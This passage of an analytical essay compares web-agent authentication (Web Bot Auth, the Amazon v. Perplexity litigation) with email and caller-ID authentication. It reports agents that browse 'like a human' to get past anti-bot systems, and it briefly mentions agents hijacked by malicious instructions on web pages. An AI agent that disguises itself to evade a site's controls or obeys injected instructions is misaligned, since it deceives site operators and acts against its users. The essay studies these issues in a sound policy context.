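Staufer and colleagues did not test what the agents sent. The 21 agents with "no documented default" therefore don't necessarily hide what they are, although Staufer and colleagues sometimes write as if all 21 do. Some of the business platforms leave disclosure to their customers, and some probably spend little time on the open web. The evidence is stronger for the six agents that resemble people, because their practice is documented. Browser Use advertised that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

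The index describes December 2025, and agents have multiplied since. In *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Rijo (2026) attributes 57.4% of web requests to machines, but that figure covers all automated traffic, signed or not. An online explainer, *web-bot-auth*, lists OpenAI as signing, Google as experimenting, and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud division and Vercel as checking signatures for the websites they serve. Nobody seems to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a valid signature in late 2026, or measured how often attackers impersonate signed agents or how often signed agents commit fraud or send spam, so it is too early to claim that signing has reduced abuse.

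### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser named Comet. The browser's optional Assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and buy them. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that made Amazon's advertising and upselling less effective.

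Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, an appeals court had already held in 2016 that the company Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to enter Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had shared their passwords with it. In March 2026 a district judge followed that case and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts during the lawsuit.

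On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The decision depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission, and the judges concluded that the customer, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

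McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but stresses that it is narrow. The judges declined to set general legal rules for agents or to decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that Amazon may still bring claims against users, and that a software company which does more of the work itself could exceed a legal limit that has not yet been defined.

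Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then shifted its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. The ruling depended on what those servers do, so new evidence about them could matter a great deal. The injunction is gone and the lawsuit is back in the district court, but the appeals court never decided whether Amazon can use its terms of service to keep Comet out.

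That same weekend Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. But Amazon had asked Meta to leave the store altogether, so a signature was unlikely to get Muse in and would have made it easier to block.

Honest agents, like fraudsters, have a reason not to sign when a site doesn't want agents at all. A shop may not want them for commercial reasons unrelated to fraud. Laws that require bots to disclose themselves could change this incentive. Without such laws, agents will probably sign only where a signature gets them better treatment.

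Signing Comet's requests would also be awkward because Comet runs on customers' laptops. ChatGPT Agent runs on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI can guard the key. Perplexity would have to put a key on every customer's laptop, where someone could extract it, or have its servers sign each request remotely. Neither method would help Amazon much in working out who is responsible for a fraudulent order, because Amazon already has the customer's account.

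### Who decides which agents get in

Most websites will leave signature checks to the company that already filters their traffic, and a handful of companies, including Cloudflare, do this for much of the web. Critics fear that by choosing which signers to trust by default, these companies will end up deciding which agents can use the web. A new search engine or a student's research crawler might then need Cloudflare's approval in addition to each site's, or in practice instead of it.

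According to the minutes of the IETF's November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), one speaker called it "a bad outcome" if a site can block Consumer Reports, which tests products on behalf of shoppers. Daniel Gillmor raised the case of a bot that checks what prices an anonymous person would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Alissa Cooper thought that commercial companies would be fine and that the group should concentrate on independent, well-meaning operators with few resources. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information more broadly in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, arguing that people need it to find, preserve and analyse what is online.

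Cloudflare and Google can reply that the protocol doesn't need a gatekeeper. Under Meunier and Major's draft, anyone with a web address can publish a key and start signing, without registering with Cloudflare or having an earlier relationship with the site. Each site sets its own policy. The draft also states that a missing signature is not evidence of bad behaviour and gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned visitors differently. A companion proposal, which Meunier co-wrote, describes registries that list operators' key directories, so sites need not all depend on one company's list. Cloudflare also argues that the present arrangement is unfair to websites because, by its count, they bear the burden of nearly all of 14 problems that agents cause.

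The reply is right about the protocol, but the critics mostly worry about the market. Being allowed to sign requests helps little if sites don't trust unfamiliar signers, and Friedman and Resnick's model suggests that sites will have good reason not to trust them. A busy site owner will probably accept the default list. The companies that compile such lists also sell bot protection, and two of them, Google and Amazon, run agents or shops of their own. This doesn't show that they will abuse their position, but a statement in a technical draft can't prevent them from doing so.

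A design that hides the sender would address the critics' concerns more directly. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to separate wanted from unwanted bots, and to limit how many requests each makes, without tying a request to a particular sender. Gillmor's price-checking bot could then use a site without identifying itself, but the site could no longer trace an abusive request to a company.

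### The IETF after November 2026

The IETF formed its Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025. Its charter, quoted in the IETF's *WG Action*, describes bots proving that they belong to a company, developer or product, but doesn't require them to prove which person they act for. The group missed its deadline of the end of April 2026 for submitting standards for approval. The agenda for its July meeting (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to Meunier and Major's proposal and Rescorla and Barnes's anonymous one. By September the group had adopted Meunier and Major's proposal as an official working draft, which is not yet a finished standard.

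Identifying agents was a recurring theme of the next meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2026, according to Flanagan. The subject came up in three other groups:

- The OAuth group maintains the standard that lets one application act in another with a user's permission, as when a calendar app reads someone's email.
- The WIMSE group works on identities for programs that run across several computer systems.
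- A session named AUDIT discussed how to trace what agents do with the authority that people delegate to them. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a subject deserves a working group.

AUDIT comes closest to the missing link between agent and principal, and it is also the least advanced of the three.

Flanagan thought much of the discussion revisited old problems. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) likewise proposes applying existing OAuth and WIMSE standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Its authors include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon and the identity company Okta. Agreement on the wider programme has been harder to reach. At a July session on how agents should communicate with one another, participants favoured a new working group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to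 38, Forkast reported.

At the November 2025 meeting, John Levine told the Web Bot Auth group that its task felt very similar to fighting email spam, where systems for judging senders' reputations still weren't perfect after three decades. He advised the group to study that history, including its bad ideas.

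## Email authentication and spam

The history that Levine recommended starts in 1981 with the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), the rules mail servers follow to pass messages to one another. According to *Real or Fake?*, the security firm TrustedSec's guide to forging email, SMTP's designers assumed that every computer on the network would give accurate information about the sender. Spammers later exploited this assumption, and engineers responded with three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which tie a message to an internet domain such as bank.example.

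### Why anyone could forge a sender

The US Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), a report to Congress, describes how email is sent. The sending server gives its own name, the sender's address, the recipient's address and then the message. Only the recipient's address has to be correct for the message to arrive. The sender's address at this stage is like the return address on an envelope. The message has its own "From" line, like the address at the top of a letter, and SMTP doesn't require the two addresses to match. Recipients normally see only the From line.

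About a third of the spam that FTC staff examined in 2003 had false information in the "From" line. Bounced messages and angry replies went to the address's real owner. In one FTC case, a victim found 40,000 rejected messages in his inbox.

### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

All three checks use the Domain Name System, where the owner of a domain can publish short records for anyone to look up.

1. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner publishes a list of the network addresses that may send the domain's mail. The receiving server looks up the domain on the envelope and checks whether the message came from a listed address. It ignores the From line.
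2. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message, including the From line, and names the domain that is signing. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key and checks the signature. Any domain can sign any message, so a valid signature doesn't show that the From line is true.
3. With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the receiving server compares the From line with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM. At least one of them has to match. The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail: "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat the message as suspicious) or "reject".

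Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the current rules for the third check. (This is the same Levine who advised the Web Bot Auth group.)

Suppose a bank owns bank.example and a fraudster owns crook.example. The fraudster has correctly set up SPF and DKIM for crook.example, but writes the bank's address in the From line.

| | Genuine message | Forged message |
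|---|---|---|
| From line | alerts@bank.example | alerts@bank.example |
| SPF | The envelope names bank.example, and the server is on the bank's list. Pass. | The envelope names crook.example, and the server is on the fraudster's list. Pass. |
| DKIM | The bank's key signed the message. Pass. | The fraudster's key signed the message. Pass. |
| DMARC | Both domains match the From line. Pass. | Neither domain matches the From line. Fail. |

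The forgery passes the first two checks because the fraudster controls crook.example, and only DMARC catches it. If the bank's policy is "reject", many receiving servers will refuse the message, although the standard leaves the final decision to them.

### The registry that the FTC advised against

Congress asked the FTC to plan a National Do Not Email Registry, modelled on the Do Not Call list for telephone marketing. The FTC advised against it, fearing that it would become a "National Do Spam Registry". A marketer would submit a mailing list and get it back without the registered addresses. A spammer could do the same, compare the two lists and learn that every missing address was real. Scrambling the registered addresses wouldn't help, because the spammer could scramble the submitted list in the same way and make the same comparison.

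The FTC also doubted that it could find the people who abused the registry. One large internet provider collected over 45 million spam messages in 2003 and linked about 2.6 million of them to someone responsible. It identified 271 parties but had enough information to sue or warn only 91 of them. Identifying each of those 91 took about 133 hours of work, before any litigation.

The FTC therefore wanted authentication first. It expected authentication to help email providers filter spam better and to let investigators ask a domain's operator for records that might lead to the sender. It thought authentication and better filters together "would greatly reduce the volume of spam". One marketing executive it interviewed expected all email to be authenticated within a year, while a technologist at the internet provider Comcast thought a solid solution might take two years or more. If the industry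 couldn't agree on a standard, the FTC was prepared to consider imposing one.

### Slow adoption

Even the Comcast estimate was much too optimistic. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) cites an early scan that found SPF records on only about 37% of the million most popular domains. DMARC came later, and its early adoption was lower, at 4.6% of the top million domains in 2017, according to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018).

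*Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) reports that email administrators saw the value of anti-spoofing checks but complained of technical flaws. If someone forwards a message, it arrives from a server that isn't on the original sender's list of approved servers, and SPF fails. If a mailing list adds a footer, the message no longer matches its signature, and DKIM can fail too.

Adoption rose much faster under a government order. In 2017 the United States told its federal civilian agencies to adopt all three checks and move to a "reject" policy. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months.

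Recent figures for everyone else depend heavily on which domains the researchers count. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement of the top million domains that found DMARC on about 50%, with fewer than 20% asking receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, found DMARC on 58.1% of 99,300 domains, and 64.0% of those had one of the two stricter policies, or about 37% of the whole sample. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* found DMARC on only 30.4% of 5.5 million domains and a stricter policy on 12.8%. DMARCguard sells DMARC services and benefits if people think most domains are unprotected, but a sample with far more little-known domains would probably give lower figures anyway.

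The stricter policies matter because a policy of "none" gives receivers no instruction to stop forgeries. DMARC was also slow to reach the IETF's standards track. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), it did so on 20 May 2026, almost 22 years after the FTC's report.

### The Google and Yahoo sender rules

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that, from February 2024, anyone who sent 5,000 or more messages a day to their users would have to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC. A DMARC policy of "none" was enough, so senders had to make their genuine mail verifiable but didn't have to ask receiving servers to reject forgeries.

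Google phased in the penalties. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*, an alert from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, reports that senders who didn't meet the requirements first got temporary errors on a small share of their messages, and that rejections would begin in April. Bulk senders also had to keep spam reports below 0.3% of their messages. Microsoft introduced similar requirements in May 2025, and Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announced tougher enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejections.

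Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion, according to Google figures relayed in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. An earlier rule requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail had already cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Google was assessing its own policy, and Valimail sells DMARC services. Red Sift, another vendor, reports in *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* that 2.32 million more organisations adopted DMARC between February and December 2024, more than double the rate of a year earlier, which is consistent with Google's figures.

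These figures measure unauthenticated mail, which isn't the same as spam. Some of the fall must have come from honest senders who fixed their settings, and some may have come from spammers who did the same. Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day in October 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, so the drop of 265 billion equals only about eighteen days of blocked mail. Google said at the time that its filters stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Spammers were evidently still sending enormous amounts of mail two decades after the FTC's forecast, even if people saw very little of it.

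### What still passes

The fraudster can register bank-alerts.example instead of forging the bank's domain, and publish the correct records for it. Every message will then pass all three checks. Herr and Levine state that a pass does not indicate whether a message is safe or its sender honest, and that lookalike domains are outside DMARC's scope. DMARC doesn't cover the display name either, so a fraudster can write "Your Bank" next to any address.

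Hijacked accounts are harder still, because their messages come from the right domain and DMARC checks only the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. If a thief gets into an accountant's mailbox and emails new payment details to a client who knows the accountant, the message passes. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) describes business email compromise, a fraud of this general kind, as among the most financially damaging online crimes. Criminals often commit it by forging a sender, which DMARC can stop, but they can commit it just as effectively with a stolen password.

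The FTC had seen an early version of this problem in "zombie" computers, home machines that spammers controlled remotely through viruses. Microsoft's anti-spam manager estimated in 2004 that they sent between 15% and 60% of spam. The FTC hoped that authentication systems would not treat such mail as authentic, but a domain-level check seems unlikely to reject it when the infected computer sends through its owner's ordinary account.

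Configuration mistakes also let in some outright forgeries. *Split Alignment* (Hamza, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) examined 34.6 million subdomains (names such as mail.bank.example) across 3.2 million domains and found 528,000 vulnerable SPF policies. DMARC needs only one of SPF and DKIM to pass, and by default it accepts any subdomain of the domain in the From line as a match. One bad SPF record on a forgotten subdomain can therefore expose the whole organisation. An organisation might give up a rented cloud server but leave the server's network address in the SPF record. An attacker who then rents the same address can send mail as the organisation. The study found that attackers could impersonate 79,000 domains, about 2.5% of the sample, through weak subdomains.

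Security companies often point out how much phishing mail passes authentication. This shows that authentication isn't enough by itself, but it is a weak argument against using it. If every receiver refused every forgery, all the phishing mail that still arrived would have passed authentication. Measuring the benefit of authentication would require knowing how much fraud there would have been without it.

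### Why it still helped

Authentication lets a domain have a reputation. Before it, anyone could put bank.example on a message, so email providers could learn very little about the bank from complaints about bank.example. They relied instead on the network addresses that mail came from, its volume and its wording. Now they can also count complaints against the domain that passed the check. Herr and Levine add that a message that fails the check shouldn't count against the domain it names.

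Suppose bank.example sends 100,000 messages a day and recipients report 20 as spam, a rate of 0.02%. Suppose also that a domain registered last week sends 10,000 messages and recipients report 200, a rate of 2%. The second domain is far over Google's limit, and Google can block it without knowing who owns it. If Google does so before the spammer earns back the price of the domain, the spammer loses money.

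Of the two benefits the FTC expected, only better filtering has clearly arrived. Neither DMARC nor the bulk-sender rules require a domain's owner to say who they are, and Google's published results give the numbers of messages and senders, not of spammers caught. Police can still use an authenticated domain as a lead, but they have to do the rest of the tracing themselves.

### The cost to small senders

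The 2024 rules largely spared low-volume senders. Mailgun, which delivers email for businesses, says many of them had little to change, though 36.9% of senders in its survey weren't familiar with the requirements at all.

Running one's own mail server has nonetheless become more demanding. The operator has to publish the records, look after the keys and notice when something breaks. Even governments make mistakes. AutoSPF's *DMARC adoption benchmarks by industry* cites a 2025 dmarcian survey in which 60% of 713 US .gov domains had SPF errors. (Both companies sell help with such errors.) A small server also has trouble earning a reputation, because Gmail sees very little mail from, for example, a village newsletter with forty subscribers.

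The harm to mailing lists was more visible. When a member whose domain has a "reject" policy posts to a list and the list alters the message, other members' providers may refuse it. The list software may then treat those members' addresses as defunct and unsubscribe them, even though they were only recipients. Herr and Levine say that domains whose users post to mailing lists should not publish "reject", and that receivers must not refuse mail solely because of that policy. They concede that few receivers take such care and that their advice is unlikely to change this. Mailing lists have worked around the problem by rewriting the From line, often replacing the author's address with the list's own. After a decade of work, no better fix is in wide use.

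An easy way to comply with the rules is to pay a large company to handle the mail. After adjusting for domain popularity, the Internet Society found DMARC on 89.4% of domains using Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those using Google Workspace, compared with 58.1% for its whole sample. This may be only because organisations that pay for these services are better run. But if the rules do push small senders towards Google and Microsoft, the companies that decide which mail to accept will also send more of it.

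### A domain as a pseudonym

Senders give up relatively little privacy by authenticating their email, because a domain can be a pseudonym. A blogger who writes under an assumed name can register a domain, sign every message and build a good reputation without revealing their identity to readers.

Readers once had a fair chance of finding out who owned a domain, because domain sellers published each owner's name, postal address and telephone number in a public directory called WHOIS. Since the European Union's data protection law took effect in May 2018, most sellers have hidden personal details from the public. An investigator now has to ask the seller, who may require a court order. This protects a blogger from stalkers, but it also makes the owner of bank-alerts.example harder to identify. The details may also be false. The FTC noted the same problem with email accounts, where it got more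 useful leads from payment records and network addresses than from the names people had given.

Email authentication can reduce privacy. A DKIM signature can help prove that a leaked email is genuine, which the sender may regret years later. DMARC's summary reports can reveal a small organisation's correspondence patterns. According to Herr and Levine, most email providers refuse to send the more detailed reports on individual messages that fail authentication because they are too intrusive.

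### From email to agents

Signed web requests work much like DKIM, since a company uses its domain to vouch for traffic from many users. Agent companies could also benefit from copying DMARC. A company whose agents always sign could publish a policy asking websites to refuse any unsigned request that uses its name. This would protect it from impostors, as a DMARC "reject" policy protects a bank from forged email. Hijacking would remain a problem, because an agent that obeys a malicious instruction on a web page still signs with its real key.

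Gmail's strongest measure against spam, requiring all mail to be authenticated, would be much harder for websites to apply to agents. Gmail can require authentication because honest senders of every kind can comply, so a spammer can't pass off unsigned mail as legitimate. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so a website that refused every unsigned request would block people too. An agent can therefore pass for a person by leaving its requests unsigned.

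Email providers also have time and information that most websites lack. They can examine a whole message before anyone reads it and put it in a spam folder if they are unsure, whereas an agent's order or public comment on a website may take effect immediately. Gmail learns about a bad domain from complaints across a huge number of mailboxes, while a small shop sees only its own visitors. Websites could pool their reports through a company such as Cloudflare, but that would give the company still more say over which agents get in.

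New names are also cheaper for agents than for email senders, since a domain costs a few dollars and a key pair costs almost nothing. Websites would have to attach reputations to something scarcer than a key, such as a domain or a paid account, or treat every new key with suspicion. Neither would do much to stop harassment, which takes only a few messages.

The FTC thought the telephone was easier to police than email. Callers paid for their calls, so phone companies kept billing records that linked calls to customers.

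## Caller ID authentication and robocalls

A phone company's billing records show which customer placed a call, but the person who answers sees only the caller ID number. The caller's equipment can supply that number, and internet calling software makes it easy to supply somebody else's. Scammers use this trick, called spoofing, to pose as a bank or to show a local number that people are more likely to answer.

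The United States requires phone companies to sign their customers' calls, much as mail servers sign email. The system is named STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards behind it. Unlike a mail server, the phone company also states how well it knows the caller.

### How a call gets its signature

Suppose a dentist's office calls a patient. The steps below follow *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies.

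1. The office's phone company writes a short record containing the caller's number and an attestation, which is a grade of A, B or C.
2. The company signs the record with its private key and attaches it to the call, along with the location of the matching public key.
3. The call passes through several other companies, which forward the record.
4. The patient's phone company fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then use the result to decide whether to connect the call, block it or label it as likely spam.

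An A attestation means that the signer knows the customer and that the customer has a right to use the number. A B means that the signer knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. A C means only that the call entered the signer's network, perhaps from abroad.

To sign calls, a company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the conditions for getting and losing a certificate.

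The record can travel only over networks that use internet technology. If a company in the middle of the path still runs older switching equipment, the record disappears and the patient's company receives an unsigned call. A later company can sign the call again, but it has never dealt with the dentist, so it can honestly give only a C.

### Five years of signed calls

The TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019, required phone companies to adopt the system. Large companies had to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, and many small ones had up to two more years.

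More than five years after that deadline, about half of calls arrive signed. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8%, the highest TransNexus has recorded. The company sells call-signing software and counts the calls its customers receive from other companies. TNS (2026), another vendor, found signatures on 85% of calls between the largest carriers in 2025, but on only 17.5% of calls between smaller ones.

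TransNexus also estimates how many calls at each level are robocalls, meaning automated or prerecorded calls. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| Attestation | Share of all calls | Robocalls at this level | Share of signed robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 45% |

A call graded C is almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A, so the grades are somewhat informative. But robocallers can easily get an A. Among the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls, 71% of signed calls were graded A. TransNexus estimates that 3.2% of all calls are robocalls, which would mean at least two in five robocalls arrive signed.

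The number of robocalls has fallen only a little. *Robocalls spike to pre-pandemic levels* (Morris, 2021) reported that Americans received over 159 million a day in February 2021, just before the mandate. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported about 139 million a day for July 2026, roughly 12% fewer. Both figures come from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, and include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Unwanted calls may not have fallen at all. YouMail's chief executive told Telecompetitor that telemarketing and scam calls came to nearly 30 billion a year and were still increasing.

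The FCC's report to Congress, *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), counts 57,075 complaints about deceptive caller ID in 2021 and 29,180 in 2024, a drop of 49%. Complaints about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list fell by only 25% over the same period, and those complaints rose between 2023 and 2024. Complaints are a rough measure, since people often can't tell that a number is false and may give up reporting. Still, one would expect this pattern if signing had made spoofing harder and robocallers had responded by renting real numbers.

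A phone company can truthfully give an A-level attestation to a robocaller who rents a number, because it knows the customer and the customer has a right to use the number. Telecompetitor notes that a single loan campaign can use thousands of numbers, so blocking one of them achieves little. The FCC (2025) acknowledged in December that robocallers were getting around its protections through the growing number of internet phone companies with access to numbers.

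The FCC's first assessment, in 2022, found STIR/SHAKEN effective at authenticating caller ID but warned that some companies might be applying the standards incorrectly, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations, point out that the FCC had chosen to judge how well the system authenticates callers instead of whether it reduces robocalls. By that standard, the system could succeed without reducing robocalls at all. By May 2026, the FCC was more critical. It wrote that "many bad actor providers remain" and proposed stricter rules on who may give an A-level attestation.

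### Following a call back

An older way to find a caller doesn't depend on signatures. Each phone company records which company handed it a call. The Industry Traceback Group, run by a telecommunications trade association, first asks the company whose customer received a suspicious call where the call came from. It then asks the next company the same question, and so on until it reaches the company where the call began or a company can't or won't answer.

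Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for every step in tracing a call. Since January 2024 the FCC has given each company 24 hours to reply to a trace request. Industry Traceback Group (2025) reports that its traces in 2024 took 4.9 steps on average, so a typical trace should finish within about five days if every company replies on time. That year, 77 companies ignored three or more requests. In November 2026 the FCC told all US operators to stop accepting calls from eight companies that had failed to respond, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

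A signature often fails to reduce the whole process to one step, even though it names the company that vouched for the call. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the company where the call began had signed it in 65% of traces. In about 1,000 traces, a company further along the path had given the call an A or a B, although it probably had no direct knowledge of the caller. Some signers didn't appear in the call's path at all. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects that some signers deliberately send calls through older networks, where the signature is lost, to "launder their identity".

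Traceback still works when calls cross these old networks, but only on a tiny scale. The group traced 3,606 suspected robocalls in 2024, or roughly one for every eight million unwanted calls by YouMail's count. Each trace represents a campaign that may include millions of calls, so the coverage is better than that ratio suggests. In 69% of completed traces, the company where the call began warned the caller or cut them off, down from 84% in 2023. A warning carries no penalty, and a caller who is cut off can sign up with another company.

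Some callers have found ways to make traces lead to the wrong place. The Industry Traceback Group describes phone companies that impersonate other phone companies, even registering similar web addresses. In about 7% of completed traces, the company replied that someone had hacked its customer's account. The group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and place calls from ordinary mobile numbers. Some countries try to stop this by registering every SIM card to a named person.

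### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid an acquaintance $150 to make the recording with AI. He also made the caller ID show the number of a well-known local political operative who had nothing to do with the scheme. Kramer hired a marketing firm, Life Corporation, which sent calls through the phone company Lingo Telecom.

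CyberScoop reported that Lingo carried 3,978 of about 9,581 calls and gave each call it carried an A-level attestation. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Lingo had not checked whether Life Corporation's customers had a right to use the number. By giving the calls a B-level attestation, Lingo would have warned other companies that this right was unverified. The FCC (2024) said the false A-level attestation made those companies less likely to detect the spoofing.

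Traceback led to Lingo, and Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to investigate, and New Hampshire's attorney general publicly named Life Corporation. Kramer's name became public later that month, after the man who made the recording spoke to NBC News, and Kramer then admitted his part.

By the standards of the MJ Rathbun case, this was excellent attribution. It took about five weeks to get from an anonymous recording to a named person who admitted responsibility. Punishing him proved harder:

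- The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 and referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department in December.
- New Hampshire charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not approved its date. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all charges.
- Lingo faced a proposed fine of $2 million and settled in August 2024 for $1 million. It also agreed to vet its customers and to give an A only when it had itself assigned the number to the caller.

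The FCC lists ten sets of robocall penalties, including Kramer's fine, that it has referred to the Justice Department for non-payment since 2018. In 2024 the government collected no fines under the main robocall law. The last factor in the first section's deterrence calculation, the chance that an identified culprit pays, would be close to zero.

Lingo was easier to punish because it needed the FCC's permission to stay in business. The signatures also simplified the FCC's case, since the agency only had to show that Lingo had vouched for a number it hadn't checked, not that Lingo knew what the recording said.

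### What the signer stands to lose

Lingo probably earned only about $40 from these calls, assuming one cent per call, since wholesale rates to US mobile phones are below a cent a minute. If phone companies expected a $1 million fine for every careless A-level attestation, they would check far more than they do. But few false attestations involve a president's voice or attract this much attention. A company that carries 100 million robocalls a year at one cent each earns $1 million, and the FCC may never pursue it.

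Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that phone companies earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Companies further along a call's path are paid too. Consumer advocates said that other companies learned from repeated traces that one small provider, SK Teleco, was a source of scam calls, but kept accepting its traffic.

A provider that loses its certificate can return under a new name, which weakens what should be a serious penalty. STI-GA (2026), the governance authority, reports that FCC enforcement and other orders led to the removal of many authorised providers in 2025 and the addition of many others. Setting up an internet phone company takes little more than rented servers and a website, and traces in 2025 found 30 or more previously unseen providers each month. Friedman and Resnick analysed the problem of participants starting again under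 a new name so easily, but here the participant is also the party that vouches for callers.

An attestation is therefore more reliable when its signer has more to lose by vouching wrongly. An A from a large carrier with millions of customers and a long record is good evidence about a caller, while an A from a company that opened last month is very weak evidence, even though the cryptography is identical. For this reason, TransNexus advises phone companies to track each signer's reputation, as email providers do with domains.

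The same would apply to a company that issues credentials certifying that an agent has a verified principal. It would earn a fee for each agent it approves, but its mistakes would harm strangers. Requiring issuers to post a deposit, or making them liable for fraud by principals they never checked, would give them a reason to turn customers away. Either rule would also favour large issuers, which can afford the risk.

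### Making phone companies vet their customers

The FCC requires phone companies to know their customers and to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls. It has mostly let the companies choose their methods, but since 2025 it has been getting more specific.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), in force since September 2025, requires a company that hires someone else to sign its calls to choose the attestations itself and use its own certificate. In December 2025 the FCC tightened the certifications required of internet phone companies that get numbers directly. It added conditions in November 2026, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. That month it also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers, according to Mack's *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct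 access to US phone numbers* (2026).

Two FCC proposals from spring 2026 concern identity more directly. In April the agency asked what information phone companies should collect from new and renewing customers, and how they should verify it. In May it proposed requiring providers to check other phone companies before accepting their calls. A provider would have to ask for the other company's legal name, a real business address, copies of its leaders' government identification and the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of it. Banks make similar checks on corporate customers.

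The FCC proposed the tougher checks for phone companies partly because there are so few of them. The United States has about 471 million retail phone connections but only 10,872 providers in the FCC's robocall database. David Frankel of the conferencing company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls he had analysed. If that is roughly right, checking a few thousand companies thoroughly could achieve more than checking every household, with much less loss of privacy. But it would not stop a robocaller who buys service from a respectable company using a straw principal's name.

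### Callers with good reasons to hide

A domestic violence shelter may need to call people without revealing its number, because an abuser could use the number to find it. It can withhold the number, which in the United States usually means dialling *67 first. The number still travels through the network with an instruction not to display it, so the phone companies can sign and trace the call while the recipient sees only "private". But many people ignore private calls, and some phones reject them automatically.

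The shelter can also display a different number. Federal law bans false caller ID only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, so a shelter can legally do this to protect its residents. Businesses do the same when they display a main switchboard number on outgoing calls.

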